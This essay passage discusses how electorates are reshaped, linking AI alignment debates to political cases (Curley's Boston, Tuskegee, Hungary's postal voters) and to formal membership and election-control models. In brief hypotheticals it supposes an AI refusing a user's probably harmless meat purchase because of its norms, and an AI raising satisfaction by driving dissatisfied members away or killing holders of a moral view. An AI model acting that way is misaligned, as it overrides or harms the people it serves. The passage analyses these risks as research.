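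Lazar and Manuali also conclude that, on first principles, having models vote on people's behalf seems a bad idea. They grant that a good model might follow a person's wishes more faithfully than a politician does, and that the experiment is worth running. But they doubt that the losers would have reason to accept a decision reached this way, or that the models' reasoning would be as varied as that of the people they represent. The projects they reviewed predicted votes from views people had already expressed, and gave people no chance to change their minds by talking to opponents. People also can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine.

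Summaries can exclude people without changing any list of members. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models tend to keep common points and lose rare ones, so a summary might leave out a minority's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. They would have had a chance to comment, but their objection would never reach the officials. The evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then. The objection about opacity depends less on how good the models are, because a better summary or consensus statement is not necessarily easier to check.

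An AI system that plays no part in an election and has no stake in the result gains nothing by changing who votes. Politicians still gain from it, as they did before AI. AI could also affect turnout through what Lazar and Manuali call the informal public sphere, where people discuss politics and look for information. The two would welcome language models there to moderate content, rank social media posts and help citizens who struggle with the national language. Some of those citizens might vote because a model explained how to register, or stay home because it gave them wrong information.

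Their argument also does not settle whose interests most AI systems should serve, because companies usually set the aims of their products without a public vote. Lazar and Manuali see little harm in using language models to help the public design rules for chatbots, where the stakes are lower than in government.

### Who chooses the standard?

All of these alternatives require somebody to choose a standard and impose it on people who may disagree. Baum reports that Mahendra Prasad calls a version of this the democratic imposition problem, which is the problem of keeping a procedure legitimate when its designers had to impose some values to set it up. Prasad's term concerns the design of social choice procedures, but the difficulty is at least as serious for an outside standard, because members of an electorate may be able to vote to change its rules but may have no such power over a system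 that maximises happiness.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues for keeping these choices under collective control. It identifies decisions the public could help make, from whether to build the system at all to which data, labels and training objectives to use. Different groups may deserve more weight at different stages. The paper proposes that people set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts, so that developers can't override the public with technical arguments. But someone must first decide who chooses the council, which again raises the question of whose preferences count.

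The regress affects every proposal, but some outside standards impose on people more than others. A rule against killing or disenfranchising members would have broad support among people with very different moral views. A requirement to maximise total happiness would override the views of many more people, including those who think other things matter too. This is a reason to add a few widely accepted limits to a count of preferences rather than replace the count with a complete ethical theory. Such limits would also cover most of the worst cases Baum describes, though people would still disagree about what counts as disenfranchisement.

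### Experts or the public

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) examine whether experts (the epistocratic approach) or the people affected (the democratic approach) should choose an AI system's norms. If we knew which norms were correct, we could justify them by showing that they were correct. But reasonable people disagree about which norms are correct, and about whether there is a correct answer at all, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill this gap by giving everyone affected a say.

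Some defenders of the democratic approach argue that it produces better results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, although they sometimes appear to vote against those interests. Large groups may also judge well. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

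Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom meet these conditions, and that supporters of expert rule can use the theorem too. Eleven independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority about 99% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

They find the argument that expert-led alignment may coerce people more promising. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it, the people who set those norms have restricted what the user can do. Supporters of this argument have to defend four claims to turn it into a case for democracy over expert rule.

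The norms must be able to coerce users in the first place. A user who can easily buy meat in person, or through another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer at a vegan supermarket. This changes if everyone has to shop through the same assistant.

The coercion must also be unjustified. Anyone who calls it unjustified because nobody can show that the norms are correct needs to explain how they know that coercion is wrong. Experts might also justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. To calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its value on each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, and add up the results. Suppose there is an 80% chance that buying meat is harmless and worth 1 to the user, and a 20%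 chance that it is a wrong worth −10. Buying then scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If refusing scores 0, the assistant should refuse under this rule, even though the purchase is probably harmless.

The probabilities in this rule could bring back the incentive to change the electorate. If designers based them on how many living people held each view, an AI could lower a view's probability by killing the people who held it. Basing them on the strength of the arguments for each view would avoid this, but someone would have to judge the arguments.

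Supporters of democracy must also show that a democratic procedure can justify coercion. The rules of a vote or discussion already contain values, such as equality, which some of those affected may reasonably reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, and it is close to the problem Prasad describes. Another problem is that people who disagree deeply may agree on so little that the resulting norms are too weak to regulate an AI system. Stronger norms would again coerce those who hadn't accepted them.

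Lastly, they have to show that expert-led approaches can't avoid illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum think experts might avoid it by making sure people can always choose between several systems with different norms. They conclude that perhaps neither approach is enough alone, and that a combination of expert judgment, public input and safeguards against AI monopolies may work best in at least some settings.

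Letting users choose between AI systems protects them, but it can distort a count of their preferences. A system that surveys only its current users stops counting those who switch to a rival.

Handing decisions to experts also gives anyone who wants to change the electorate a much smaller group to target. Suppose an 11-member panel favours a norm by 8 to 3. Replacing three of its supporters with opponents reverses the decision. With the same split in an electorate of a million, an attacker would have to replace more than 227,000 people. Experts may be better informed, but their appointments need stronger protection.

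### What developers' published principles say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described how the company wanted its models to behave. OpenAI aimed for models "aligned with the needs of users and developers" while advancing its mission of benefiting all of humanity. It also wanted to prevent serious harm to users or others and to protect itself from legal and reputational harm.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Models should follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. The company argued that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. This is a reason against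 letting a model decide for itself what humanity wants. But the approach doesn't avoid the imposition problem, because OpenAI still writes the Spec.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

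The Spec therefore protects outsiders without giving them a say. If a user asks for help with a letter to a neighbour, the model should consider the neighbour's circumstances but take its instructions from the user. This is closer to the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose than to a count of everyone's preferences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

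A model that follows a chain of command has no measure of preference satisfaction to raise by changing who its users are. The company that trains it may have one, for example if it judges the model by the average satisfaction of current users.

Anthropic also guides its Claude models with written principles, which it calls a constitution. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), likens OpenAI's new Spec to this method and describes the constitution as a way to make the values that shape a model more transparent. Steingrüber and Baum treat training on a constitution as a way of putting norms into a model, not of deciding what those norms should be. Experts could derive the principles from ethical theories, or the people affected could write them.

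Written principles make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company changes whose interests its models are meant to serve, but they are a less reliable guide to what the models do. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the October Spec.

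## How politicians have reshaped electorates, and what has limited them

Most of the operators described so far, who change an electorate to get the result they want, are imaginary. But many real politicians have had both the power to change who votes and a strong reason to use it. Some have driven opponents away or moved a boundary. Others have been accused of trying to win elections by speeding up citizenship or giving the vote to supporters abroad.

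### The Curley effect

James Michael Curley served four terms as mayor of Boston between 1914 and 1950. He drew his support from the city's poorest Irish residents and openly insulted its richer Protestants of English descent. Early in the First World War, a British officer asked to recruit soldiers in Boston, and Curley told him to "take every damn one of them". *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) uses his name for a strategy in which a politician enlarges his base's share of the electorate through policies that make the place poorer.

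Their model has two groups, called the Irish and the English, and an Irish mayor who wants the largest possible share of the vote. The mayor chooses a tax *q* on each English resident and gives the proceeds to the Irish. The tax can also represent worse public services for the English. Let *r* be the number of English voters for each Irish voter, and *s* the fraction of the tax that isn't wasted. Each Irish resident then receives *srq*.

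Voters prefer a candidate from their own group, reward or punish the mayor for past policies, and have random personal tastes. The tax loses the mayor more votes among the English who stay than it gains him among the Irish, because some of the money is wasted. But it also makes some of the English leave, and most of them would have voted against him.

If the random tastes are spread evenly, introducing a small tax raises the mayor's expected share of the vote when

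−*r*′*v*<sub>0</sub> / [*r*(1 + *r*)] > (1 − *s*)*v*<sub>1</sub>′ / [2(1 − *p*)].

Here −*r*′ is how fast the ratio of English to Irish falls as the tax rises, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the strength of group loyalty, *v*<sub>1</sub>′ is how strongly voters react to past gains and losses, and *p* is the probability that the challenger is also Irish. The strategy therefore works best when opponents leave readily, people vote along group lines and little money is wasted. Suppose the groups are equal in size, *v*<sub>0</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub>′ are both 1, and 40% of the tax is wasted. If the challenger is always English, the strategy works when each unit of tax lowers the ratio by more than 0.4. If half of all challengers are Irish, each unit has to lower the ratio by more than 0.8.

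People in the model move until they would be equally well off elsewhere. As the English leave, the mayor has fewer people to tax. Irish wages also fall if the two groups' work is complementary, as when one supplies capital or skills that the other needs. The Irish can lose more in wages than they gain from the tax, even if none of the revenue is wasted. Both groups may therefore end up poorer, even though the mayor is more likely to stay in office.

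The voters in this model react to the tax and the payments but not to the fall in wages, which makes the strategy look safer than it might be. Still, the strategy can win the mayor a majority even if he becomes less popular with both groups. Suppose a city has 50 Irish and 50 English voters, and the mayor has the support of 75% of the Irish and 25% of the English, half the total. If 20 English voters leave, and his support drops to 72% of the Irish and 20% of the remaining English, he now has 42 votes out of 80, or 52.5%. An AI system that maximises the share of satisfied members has the same incentive to make dissatisfied members leave.

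In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, bad policies are more attractive to a mayor when residents can move easily, because opponents leave faster, and when the mayor has a long career, because there is time to benefit from their departure. Two standard arguments in economics predict the opposite. Charles Tiebout's 1956 work led others to argue that freedom to move restrains local governments, since bad policies drive away residents and their money. Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that rulers who expect to stay in power for a long time will avoid harming the people they govern. *The Curley Effect* (2002), an earlier version of Glaeser and Shleifer's paper, adds that economists usually expect governments to abuse the taxes that change behaviour least, whereas a mayor like Curley wants taxes that change it a lot.

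### Boston, Detroit and Zimbabwe

Curley built playgrounds, bathhouses and pavements in Irish districts while the docks and the streets of wealthy Beacon Hill decayed. He raised the pay of ordinary policemen and cut that of senior officers. Between 1910 and 1950, Boston's population grew by 19.5%, compared with 39.3% for Massachusetts and 63.9% for the United States. No other American city with more than 300,000 people in 1910 grew so slowly. Boston last elected a mayor from its old Protestant elite in 1925.

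But streetcars and then cars were drawing wealthy people to the suburbs anyway, and Boston was small enough to leave easily. The strategy also helped Curley less than one might expect from the model. He lost mayoral elections in 1917, 1937, 1940, 1949, 1951 and 1955, the last three after most of the old elite had gone. One possible reason is that an Irish city produces Irish challengers, and group loyalty would not have helped him against them. In their main model, Glaeser and Shleifer assume a fixed chance of such a challenger, but they report similar results when that chance depends on who lives in the city.

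Detroit elected Coleman Young, its first Black mayor, in 1973. He won by four percentage points in a vote that split almost entirely by race, and his later margins ranged from 12 to 32 points. Young held office for 20 years. Glaeser and Shleifer give these figures for the city:

| | Around 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.51 million | 1.03 million |
| Black share of population | 43.7% | 75.7% |
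| Unemployment rate | 10.3% | 20.6% |
| Households below the poverty line | 18.6% | 29.8% |

They argue that Young encouraged white residents to leave by cutting services they valued, including a fifth of the police force in 1976, and by raising taxes. They admit they can't be sure he intended this. Young always said he supported integration, the car industry was declining, and some white residents left out of racial hostility. The figures also start several years before he took office.

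Their tax example is weaker than they suggest. In the early 1980s, Detroit raised its income tax from 2% to 3% for residents and from 0.5% to 1.5% for commuters. A resident who kept a job in the city would have cut their tax rate by 1.5 percentage points by moving to the suburbs, either before or after the increase. The increase gave a stronger reason to leave only to people who could also move their jobs.

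After white citizens opposed him in the 1985 election, Zimbabwe's leader, Robert Mugabe, told those who had not accepted African rule to find a new home. In 2000, he lost a referendum on a new constitution, and government-backed groups then seized 1,500 white-owned farms. Thousands of white people left, as did skilled Black opponents of the government, and the economy suffered badly. But white Zimbabweans were by then a very small share of voters, so their departure alone could hardly decide an election. Mugabe may have gained more by intimidating farm workers and depriving the opposition of money and organisers.

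Glaeser and Shleifer chose these cases because they fit the model, so the cases don't show how often politicians with the same opportunity take it. They suggest that New York's Irish mayors did not follow Curley's example because the city covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, so opponents could not easily move out and still commute to work. They also suggest that Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, did not follow it because he was 60 when he was elected and may have been too old to benefit from a slow change in the population. They call both explanations conjectures.

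Curley's opponents could move to nearby suburbs, but those who did gave up their votes against him. The ability to leave protects individuals better than an electorate.

Glaeser and Shleifer suggest several institutions that could reduce the effect. Term limits give politicians less reason to wait for opponents to leave, although Curley, whom a state law barred from running in 1925, won again in 1929. A wider electorate can also overrule a city, as when Massachusetts voters ended rent control by referendum. Other safeguards they mention, such as unlimited campaign contributions, give property owners more influence, and so would protect one group of voters by weakening another.

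### Moving a boundary around people

A government can also remove people from an electorate without making them move. In 1957, Alabama's legislature changed Tuskegee's boundary from a square to a 28-sided figure. According to the Black residents who sued, the change removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters, and no white residents.

The lower federal courts dismissed the case because they thought they had no power to review a boundary that a legislature had drawn. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Brown of the appeals court dissented, arguing that people who can't vote can't seek a remedy at the polls. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the case should go ahead.

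Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that states have wide power over city boundaries. The Court had earlier upheld the merger of Allegheny with Pittsburgh, even though most of Allegheny's voters opposed it. But he held that a state could not use this power to get around the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race. If the residents' account was true, he wrote, it was nearly a mathematical demonstration that the law's only purpose was to separate white and Black voters. Alabama had not suggested any other purpose.

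Justice Charles Whittaker agreed with the result but doubted that Alabama had infringed the right to vote. He reasoned that nobody has a right to vote in a city where they don't live, and that the residents could still vote on equal terms wherever the new boundary placed them. He would have struck the law down as racial segregation. The all-subjected principle has the same problem here as when a ruler expels opponents. If only those now living under the city's rules count, the new electorate is correct.

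The residents succeeded because a court outside Alabama's control could apply a rule that the state legislature could not repeal. But the protection was limited. The ruling came more than three years after the law and only gave the residents a chance to prove their case at trial. The Fifteenth Amendment covers race, so it would not have stopped a legislature from removing voters because of their party. Evidence of discrimination is also rarely as clear as the city's 28-sided boundary.

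### Speeding up and delaying citizenship

The US government faced a different accusation in 1996, that it was rushing immigrants through naturalisation so they could vote for President Bill Clinton. Pending applications at the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) had risen from about 136,000 in 1992 to 482,000 in mid-1995. The INS expected that, without action, people applying in the summer of 1996 would wait three years. In August 1995, it launched Citizenship USA, which aimed to cut the wait to six months within a year. More than a million people became citizens during the programme.

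Republicans charged that Vice President Al Gore's office had hijacked the effort for political gain, but neither party had a clean record. Government Executive's *The Politics of Citizenship* (1997) describes earlier mass ceremonies for new citizens who were expected to vote for Ronald Reagan and George Bush.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Executive Summary* reports that investigators conducted 1,829 interviews and found that the INS had started the programme to reduce the backlog, not to win votes. The INS had chosen its five target districts because they had the largest backlogs, and the investigators found no evidence that it had considered how applicants there might vote.

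The evidence about the White House was less clear. Douglas Farbrother, who worked on Gore's project to reform government agencies, told investigators that applicants had to become citizens in time to register for the election, and that he expected them to support Clinton. He said Elaine Kamarck, the project's chief, had told him this was one reason for the White House's involvement. She denied it. Several former White House officials refused to be interviewed, and Gore answered questions only in writing. The inspector general's office reports in *White House/NPR Involvement in the CUSA Program* that it was "unable to make any conclusive determination" about whether White House officials had sought a partisan advantage.

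There was also an innocent reason to mention the election, since applicants wanted to vote in it. A priest who campaigned for them in Los Angeles warned that delay would keep 300,000 Latinos from voting. When he pressed the head of the INS, Doris Meissner, she replied that the agency was there to deliver service, not votes. Officials at the INS and the Justice Department resisted some of the pressure from Gore's staff. They rejected Farbrother's plan to give local managers much more authority, and the deputy attorney general asked him to leave a meeting.

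Their independence did not ensure that the checks were done well. Investigators found that the FBI had no record of checking the fingerprints of 61,366 new citizens, and that another 124,111 sets were too poor to use. Criminal records checks were therefore never completed for 18% of the first million or so people counted. Most of them may well have been eligible, but the INS approved them without knowing whether they were. The inspector general blamed the agency's fixation on meeting the deadline, made worse by weaknesses it had long tolerated. In its *Response to Citizenship USA Report* (2000), the INS said that a system built for fewer than 300,000 applications a year had faced four times as many.

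Delaying naturalisations can change an electorate as much as speeding them up. Someone who applied in the summer of 1996 and waited three years would have missed two national elections. In 2020, advocates for immigrants feared that delays would keep hundreds of thousands of applicants from voting that November. Naturalisations fell by about a quarter that fiscal year, but the citizenship agency had closed its offices to the public for more than two months because of the pandemic, so the drop doesn't show that officials were trying to keep people from voting.

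A general rule can reduce the need to guess at motives. If officials must decide all applications within six months, in the order they arrive and with the same checks, they can do little to time naturalisations for an election. US law generally requires five years of permanent residence before naturalisation. A president therefore can't admit a large group of immigrants and count on their votes at the end of a four-year term, but can still speed up or delay the applications of people who have already qualified. A waiting period offers less protection against a politician who expects to hold office for decades.

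### Hungary's voters abroad

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and gave the vote to citizens with no address in the country. Most of them are ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring states, many from families left outside Hungary when its borders changed after the First World War. They have voted by post since 2014, and most have voted for Fidesz.

| Election | Valid postal votes | Fidesz share |
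|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Above 93% |
| 2018 | | Above 96% |
| 2022 | 264,031 | 93.9% |
| 2026 | 335,595 | 84.2% |

The 2014 figure comes from Kállai, Majtényi and Nagy's *Hungary’s electoral system and the 2026 minority vote*, and the 2018 figure from Daily News Hungary's *Orbán’s victory is even greater with the mailed votes*. Hungarian Politics' *94% of mail-in votes went to Fidesz-KDNP* (2022) gives the preliminary 2022 count, and Diplomacy & Trade (2026) gives the latest figure. Tisza, the main opposition party in 2026, won 13.8% of that year's postal vote.

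Fidesz also made voting easier for this group than for other Hungarians abroad. Emigrants who keep an address in Hungary can't vote by post and have to go to an embassy or consulate, or travel home. About 91,000 of them registered to vote at these missions in 2026. According to Daily News Hungary's *Why record overseas and transfer voting registrations could boost Hungary’s Tisza Party* (2026), people who vote there have consistently been more critical of the government than voters at home. However, voters at the missions help choose a constituency member as well as a party list, whereas postal voters choose only a list.

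The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that Hungary could justify the difference in voting methods and had not discriminated. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reports confidence in the register of voters living in Hungary but serious concerns about the postal register. Third parties may collect and deliver postal ballots, and the president of one organisation that did so in Romania publicly supported Fidesz.

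Political Capital's *Citizen Election Report* (2026), produced by Hungarian monitoring groups, found that names could stay on the postal register for ten years, even after the voters had died. The state sent ballots to thousands of dead voters and had no way to tell whether anyone had used them. Hungarian officials also had no authority over unofficial collection points abroad. ODIHR found that members chosen or supported by the governing parties dominated the National Election Commission, so the commission offered little reassurance.

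Even so, opinion turned sharply against Fidesz in 2026, and loyal voters abroad could not prevent a heavy defeat. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats. Postal voters made up 6.1% of the electorate, and because they voted only for party lists, their influence was small. They raised Fidesz's share of the list vote from about 36.1% to 38.6%, and Kállai and colleagues report that this gave it one extra seat. A single seat can matter, though. In 2014, Fidesz won 133 seats, exactly the number it needed for the two-thirds majority that allowed it to change the constitution and the constituency boundaries.

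### When the sponsor benefits

Almost any extension of the vote will help one party more than another, so that alone can't make it wrong. Otherwise, a government could include people who had been wrongly shut out only when it expected them to vote for its opponents. The people who became citizens in 1996 had a claim to a decision under the existing law, whether or not Clinton stood to gain. If some officials hoped for their votes, that was a reason to watch the process closely, but not to keep eligible applicants waiting.

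The case for giving Hungary's postal voters a say is weaker, but it does not depend on their support for Fidesz. Many come from families that lost their citizenship when the borders moved, and Hungary's policies can affect their schools, pensions and right to live in the country. But most Hungarian laws do not bind them, so theorists who favour the all-subjected principle would give them less say than residents, or none. Letting them vote only for party lists is a possible compromise.

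One test for manipulation is whether the sponsor of a voting change applies its reasons to people who are likely to vote against it. If distance justifies a postal vote for a Hungarian in Romania, it also justifies one for a Hungarian in London who has kept an address in Budapest, but Fidesz gave a postal vote only to the Hungarian in Romania. This unequal treatment is better evidence of manipulation than Fidesz's share of the postal vote, which may only show that people supported the government that gave them the vote.

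The same check applies to Fidesz's successor, Tisza, which has promised to reform the electoral law. Daily News Hungary's *Péter Magyar pledged fairer electoral system* reports that its plans are still unclear. Abolishing the vote for citizens without a Hungarian address would remove a group that preferred Fidesz to Tisza by about six to one. Letting all Hungarians abroad vote by post and removing the dead from the register would correct the unfairness without taking the vote away from anyone.

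## Whether a membership rule can protect itself

The Black residents of Tuskegee could challenge their removal because a federal court had power over the Alabama legislature. Many groups have no such authority above them. Their current members decide who joins, who leaves and how to make later decisions, so a majority can choose the future electorate. Economists have studied when such a group will keep or change its membership rule.

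### Rulers who refuse a reform they would like

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) describes a country with an elite and a middle class. Under absolute monarchy, the elite decides everything. A constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough security to invest, and the extra tax revenue would make the elite better off. But the middle class would then also choose the next regime, and it would choose full democracy, in which the elite loses its privileges. The payoffs below are illustrative.

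| | Absolute monarchy | Constitutional monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's payoff per period | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle class's payoff per period | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Who chooses the next regime | Elite | Middle class | Middle class |

Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to the next period relative to the present one. If the elite reforms, it gets 8 once and 2 in every later period, which is worth 8 + 2β/(1 − β). If it refuses, it gets 5 in every period, which is worth 5/(1 − β). With β at 0.9, reform is worth 26 and refusal 50. The elite would reform only if β were below 0.5. A patient elite therefore keeps absolute monarchy, although both classes would be better off under a constitutional one.

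Acemoglu and colleagues generalise this to any finite group with a finite set of possible arrangements. Each arrangement determines how well off everyone is and which coalitions have the power to change it. They assume that a winning coalition still wins if more people join it, that two coalitions with no members in common can't both win, and that the preferences of winning coalitions don't form a cycle. People are patient and foresee what others will do. Everyone loses one period's payoff each time the arrangement changes. The earlier example doesn't include this loss. In each period, either every alternative can come to a vote or everyone can get a turn to propose one.

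Under these assumptions, the group moves in one step to an arrangement that it then keeps. We can find the stable arrangements by working backwards. Democracy is stable because the middle class prefers no other arrangement. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because those who hold power in it prefer democracy. The elite is therefore in effect choosing between absolute monarchy and democracy, and it prefers absolute monarchy.

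Two general results follow. First, an arrangement can last even if a group with the power to change it would prefer something else, as long as no *stable* alternative appeals to a powerful enough group. Second, a stable arrangement can be worse for everyone than another.

Both results apply to clubs whose members vote on admissions, a problem that the economist Kevin Roberts had studied in 1999. Suppose a club has three members, and all three would prefer a club of five. Once the club had five members, member 3 and the two newcomers would form a majority and vote to expand to seven, which members 1 and 2 would dislike. Members 1 and 2 therefore vote against admitting anyone, and the club stays at three.

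Members' fear of being expelled next can also protect others from expulsion. Suppose a group shares a fixed benefit equally, and more than half of its members can expel the rest. In a group of three, two members can expel the third, and the remaining pair is safe because neither can outvote the other. In a group of four, an expulsion takes three votes, but one of the three remaining members would then be expelled by the other two. If everyone can foresee who that is, that member votes against the first expulsion and the group of four survives. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A group of 128 survives, while a group of 100 shrinks to 64.

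That protection depends on foresight and on the number of members, which an outsider could change. Persuading one member to leave the group of four would make it unstable. Stability also does not make an arrangement fair, since in the first example it keeps the middle class out of power permanently.

The elite and the middle class could both gain if the middle class could promise to stop at constitutional monarchy. But once in power, the middle class would have no reason to keep the promise. The model allows arrangements that no coalition can change, and if constitutional monarchy were one of them, the elite would accept it. A limit that members cannot lift may therefore lead them to admit more people. It also stops them from correcting a mistake, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI system's initial electorate to be able to revise the rules so that it could correct mistakes.

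### Newcomers who will vote

In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev study a society in which any single member can admit any candidate. The founders and candidates are fixed, nobody leaves, and everyone knows how many periods the society will last and what everyone else wants. In the simplest version, each period a member gains 1 for every friend in the society and loses slightly more than 1 for every enemy. A friend is someone the member wants in the society, and the feeling need not be mutual.

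Members benefit from voting for their friends if there is only one period, but with more periods they also have to consider whom those friends will admit. Barberà and colleagues give an example in which a founder does best by voting for an enemy, even though the founder could admit friends without anyone's help.

The founder has five friends, and each of them has one friend of their own, called a guest. All five guests like Dana, and Dana likes Eve. The founder regards the guests, Dana and Eve as enemies. The society lasts four periods.

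If the founder admits the five friends at once, the friends admit their guests in the second period. The guests dislike Eve, so they wait until the last period to admit Dana, who would otherwise have time to admit Eve. If the founder admits Eve at the start, the guests lose this reason to wait and would admit Dana as soon as they could. The founder's friends dislike Dana, so they delay admitting the guests until the last period, when the guests can no longer admit anyone. The founder's payoffs, apart from the slight extra weight on enemies, are as follows.

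| Founder's plan | Gain from friends | Loss from enemies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the five friends at once | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Admit them one period later | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Admit them and Eve at once | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The friends' decision to delay is very close and depends on that slight extra weight, so the example shows that voting for an enemy can make sense, but not that it is common. It also shows that we can't reliably infer members' motives from whom they admit.

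A society that admits candidates on a single vote is easy to take over, because an attacker needs to win over only one member. Requiring *q* votes raises that number to *q*. But if the requirement stays the same as the society grows, *q* allies who get in can admit as many others as they like. A rule requiring a majority of current members is harder to exploit this way, although each ally who joins makes the next admission easier.

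### Letting people decide for themselves

Existing members have less power over newcomers if people become members by declaring that they belong. Kasher and Rubinstein ask when this is the only acceptable rule in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*. Their motivating cases include who counts as a Jew under Israel's Law of Return, which gives a right to citizenship, and who counts as a Sikh if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples.

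In their model, everyone in a society lists the people they consider members of a group, J, and a rule turns these lists into a decision. They set five conditions on the rule:

- *Consensus* means that if everyone agrees on whether a person belongs, the rule follows them.
- *Symmetry* means that two people receive the same status if their own opinions, and others' opinions of them, match.
- *Monotonicity* means that a member who gains a supporter remains a member, and a non-member who loses one remains outside.
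- *Independence* means that a person's status depends only on opinions about that person and on which other people belong.
- The *liberal principle* means that the group can't be empty if somebody claims to belong, and can't include everyone if somebody denies belonging.

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only one rule meets all five conditions: a person belongs if and only if that person claims to belong. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough to single out this rule. Kasher and Rubinstein had tried to show that monotonicity was also necessary by describing a rule that admits only people who name themselves and nobody else. But if everyone names the same two people, this rule leaves the group empty although both claim to belong, so it breaks the liberal principle as well as monotonicity.

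On its own, the liberal principle applies only when the group would otherwise be empty or include everyone, but symmetry and independence extend it to every other case. Anyone who thinks a medical association should be able to reject a self-declared doctor has to give up at least one of the three conditions. Kasher and Rubinstein warn that their theorem doesn't necessarily support self-identification, just as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting rules doesn't support dictatorship.

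Other conditions lead to much less attractive rules. Suppose everyone thinks that some people belong and some don't, and the rule must produce a group that is neither empty nor universal. If a person's status may depend only on opinions about that person, and the rule must respect consensus, then one individual has to decide who belongs. Majority voting fails because it can admit everyone. For example, if three people list {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each of them gets two votes, so all three are admitted.

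Kasher had earlier proposed starting with the people whom everyone accepts, then adding anyone accepted by at least one member, and repeating this until nobody new qualifies. This method doesn't satisfy the liberal principle, but he did not think fairness always requires that principle. One hostile person can also empty the group by accepting nobody, because there are then no starting members. If there are starting members, one insincere member can bring in any number of others.

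Self-identification avoids both problems, but when membership brings benefits such as citizenship or control of a temple, people have a reason to claim they belong whether or not they believe it. If membership brings a vote, political opponents also have a reason to join. In a group with 60 supporters of option A and 40 of option B, 21 outsiders who want B can declare themselves members and win by 61 to 60. The theorem doesn't address this because it assumes a fixed society whose stated opinions are sincere.

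### Requiring other people's consent

A group can guard against false claims by requiring other people to confirm them. *How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2016) examines a family of such rules with two quotas, *s* and *t*. People who claim to belong are admitted if at least *s* people, including themselves, say they qualify. People who deny belonging stay out if at least *t* people, including themselves, say they don't qualify. When *s* and *t* are both 1, the rule is self-identification.

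Yang and Dimitrov imagine an outsider who wants certain people to qualify and can add individuals to the society, delete them, or divide them into two groups that make a first selection separately. Self-identification is immune to all three methods, because nobody else's opinion affects a person's status. Adding individuals can work if *s* is 2 or more, since the new people may support the outsider's candidates, and deleting individuals can work if *t* is 2 or more, since it removes people whose objections kept somebody out.

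Immunity here protects the status of particular people but not the group's later votes, so the 21 newcomers in the previous example can still change the result. A higher *s* better stops a lone impostor, but *s* impostors can vouch for one another if the rule counts anyone's opinion. Counting only existing members' opinions prevents this but brings back the problem of members admitting their allies.

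Members might also lie about whom they consider qualified. Cho and Saporiti identify a family of rules, including these consent rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting an opinion. These rules do not protect against someone who changes which people give opinions.

### Adding and removing voters

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it would be for the official running an election to choose the winner by adding or removing voters. The official knows how everyone will vote and can't change their votes. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) reports their results and adds the case in which the official only wants to stop a particular option from winning.

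| Voting rule | Making an option win by adding or removing voters | Stopping an option from winning in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first places wins | Easy | Easy |
| Condorcet: an option must beat every other in a head-to-head vote | Hard | Easy |
| Approval: most approvals wins | Hard | Easy |

"Hard" means NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to find the answer quickly in every large case. Under plurality, the official's task is simple. If an option has 30 votes and its rivals have 34 and 31, the official can make it win by adding five of its supporters, or by removing five of the first rival's supporters and two of the second's.

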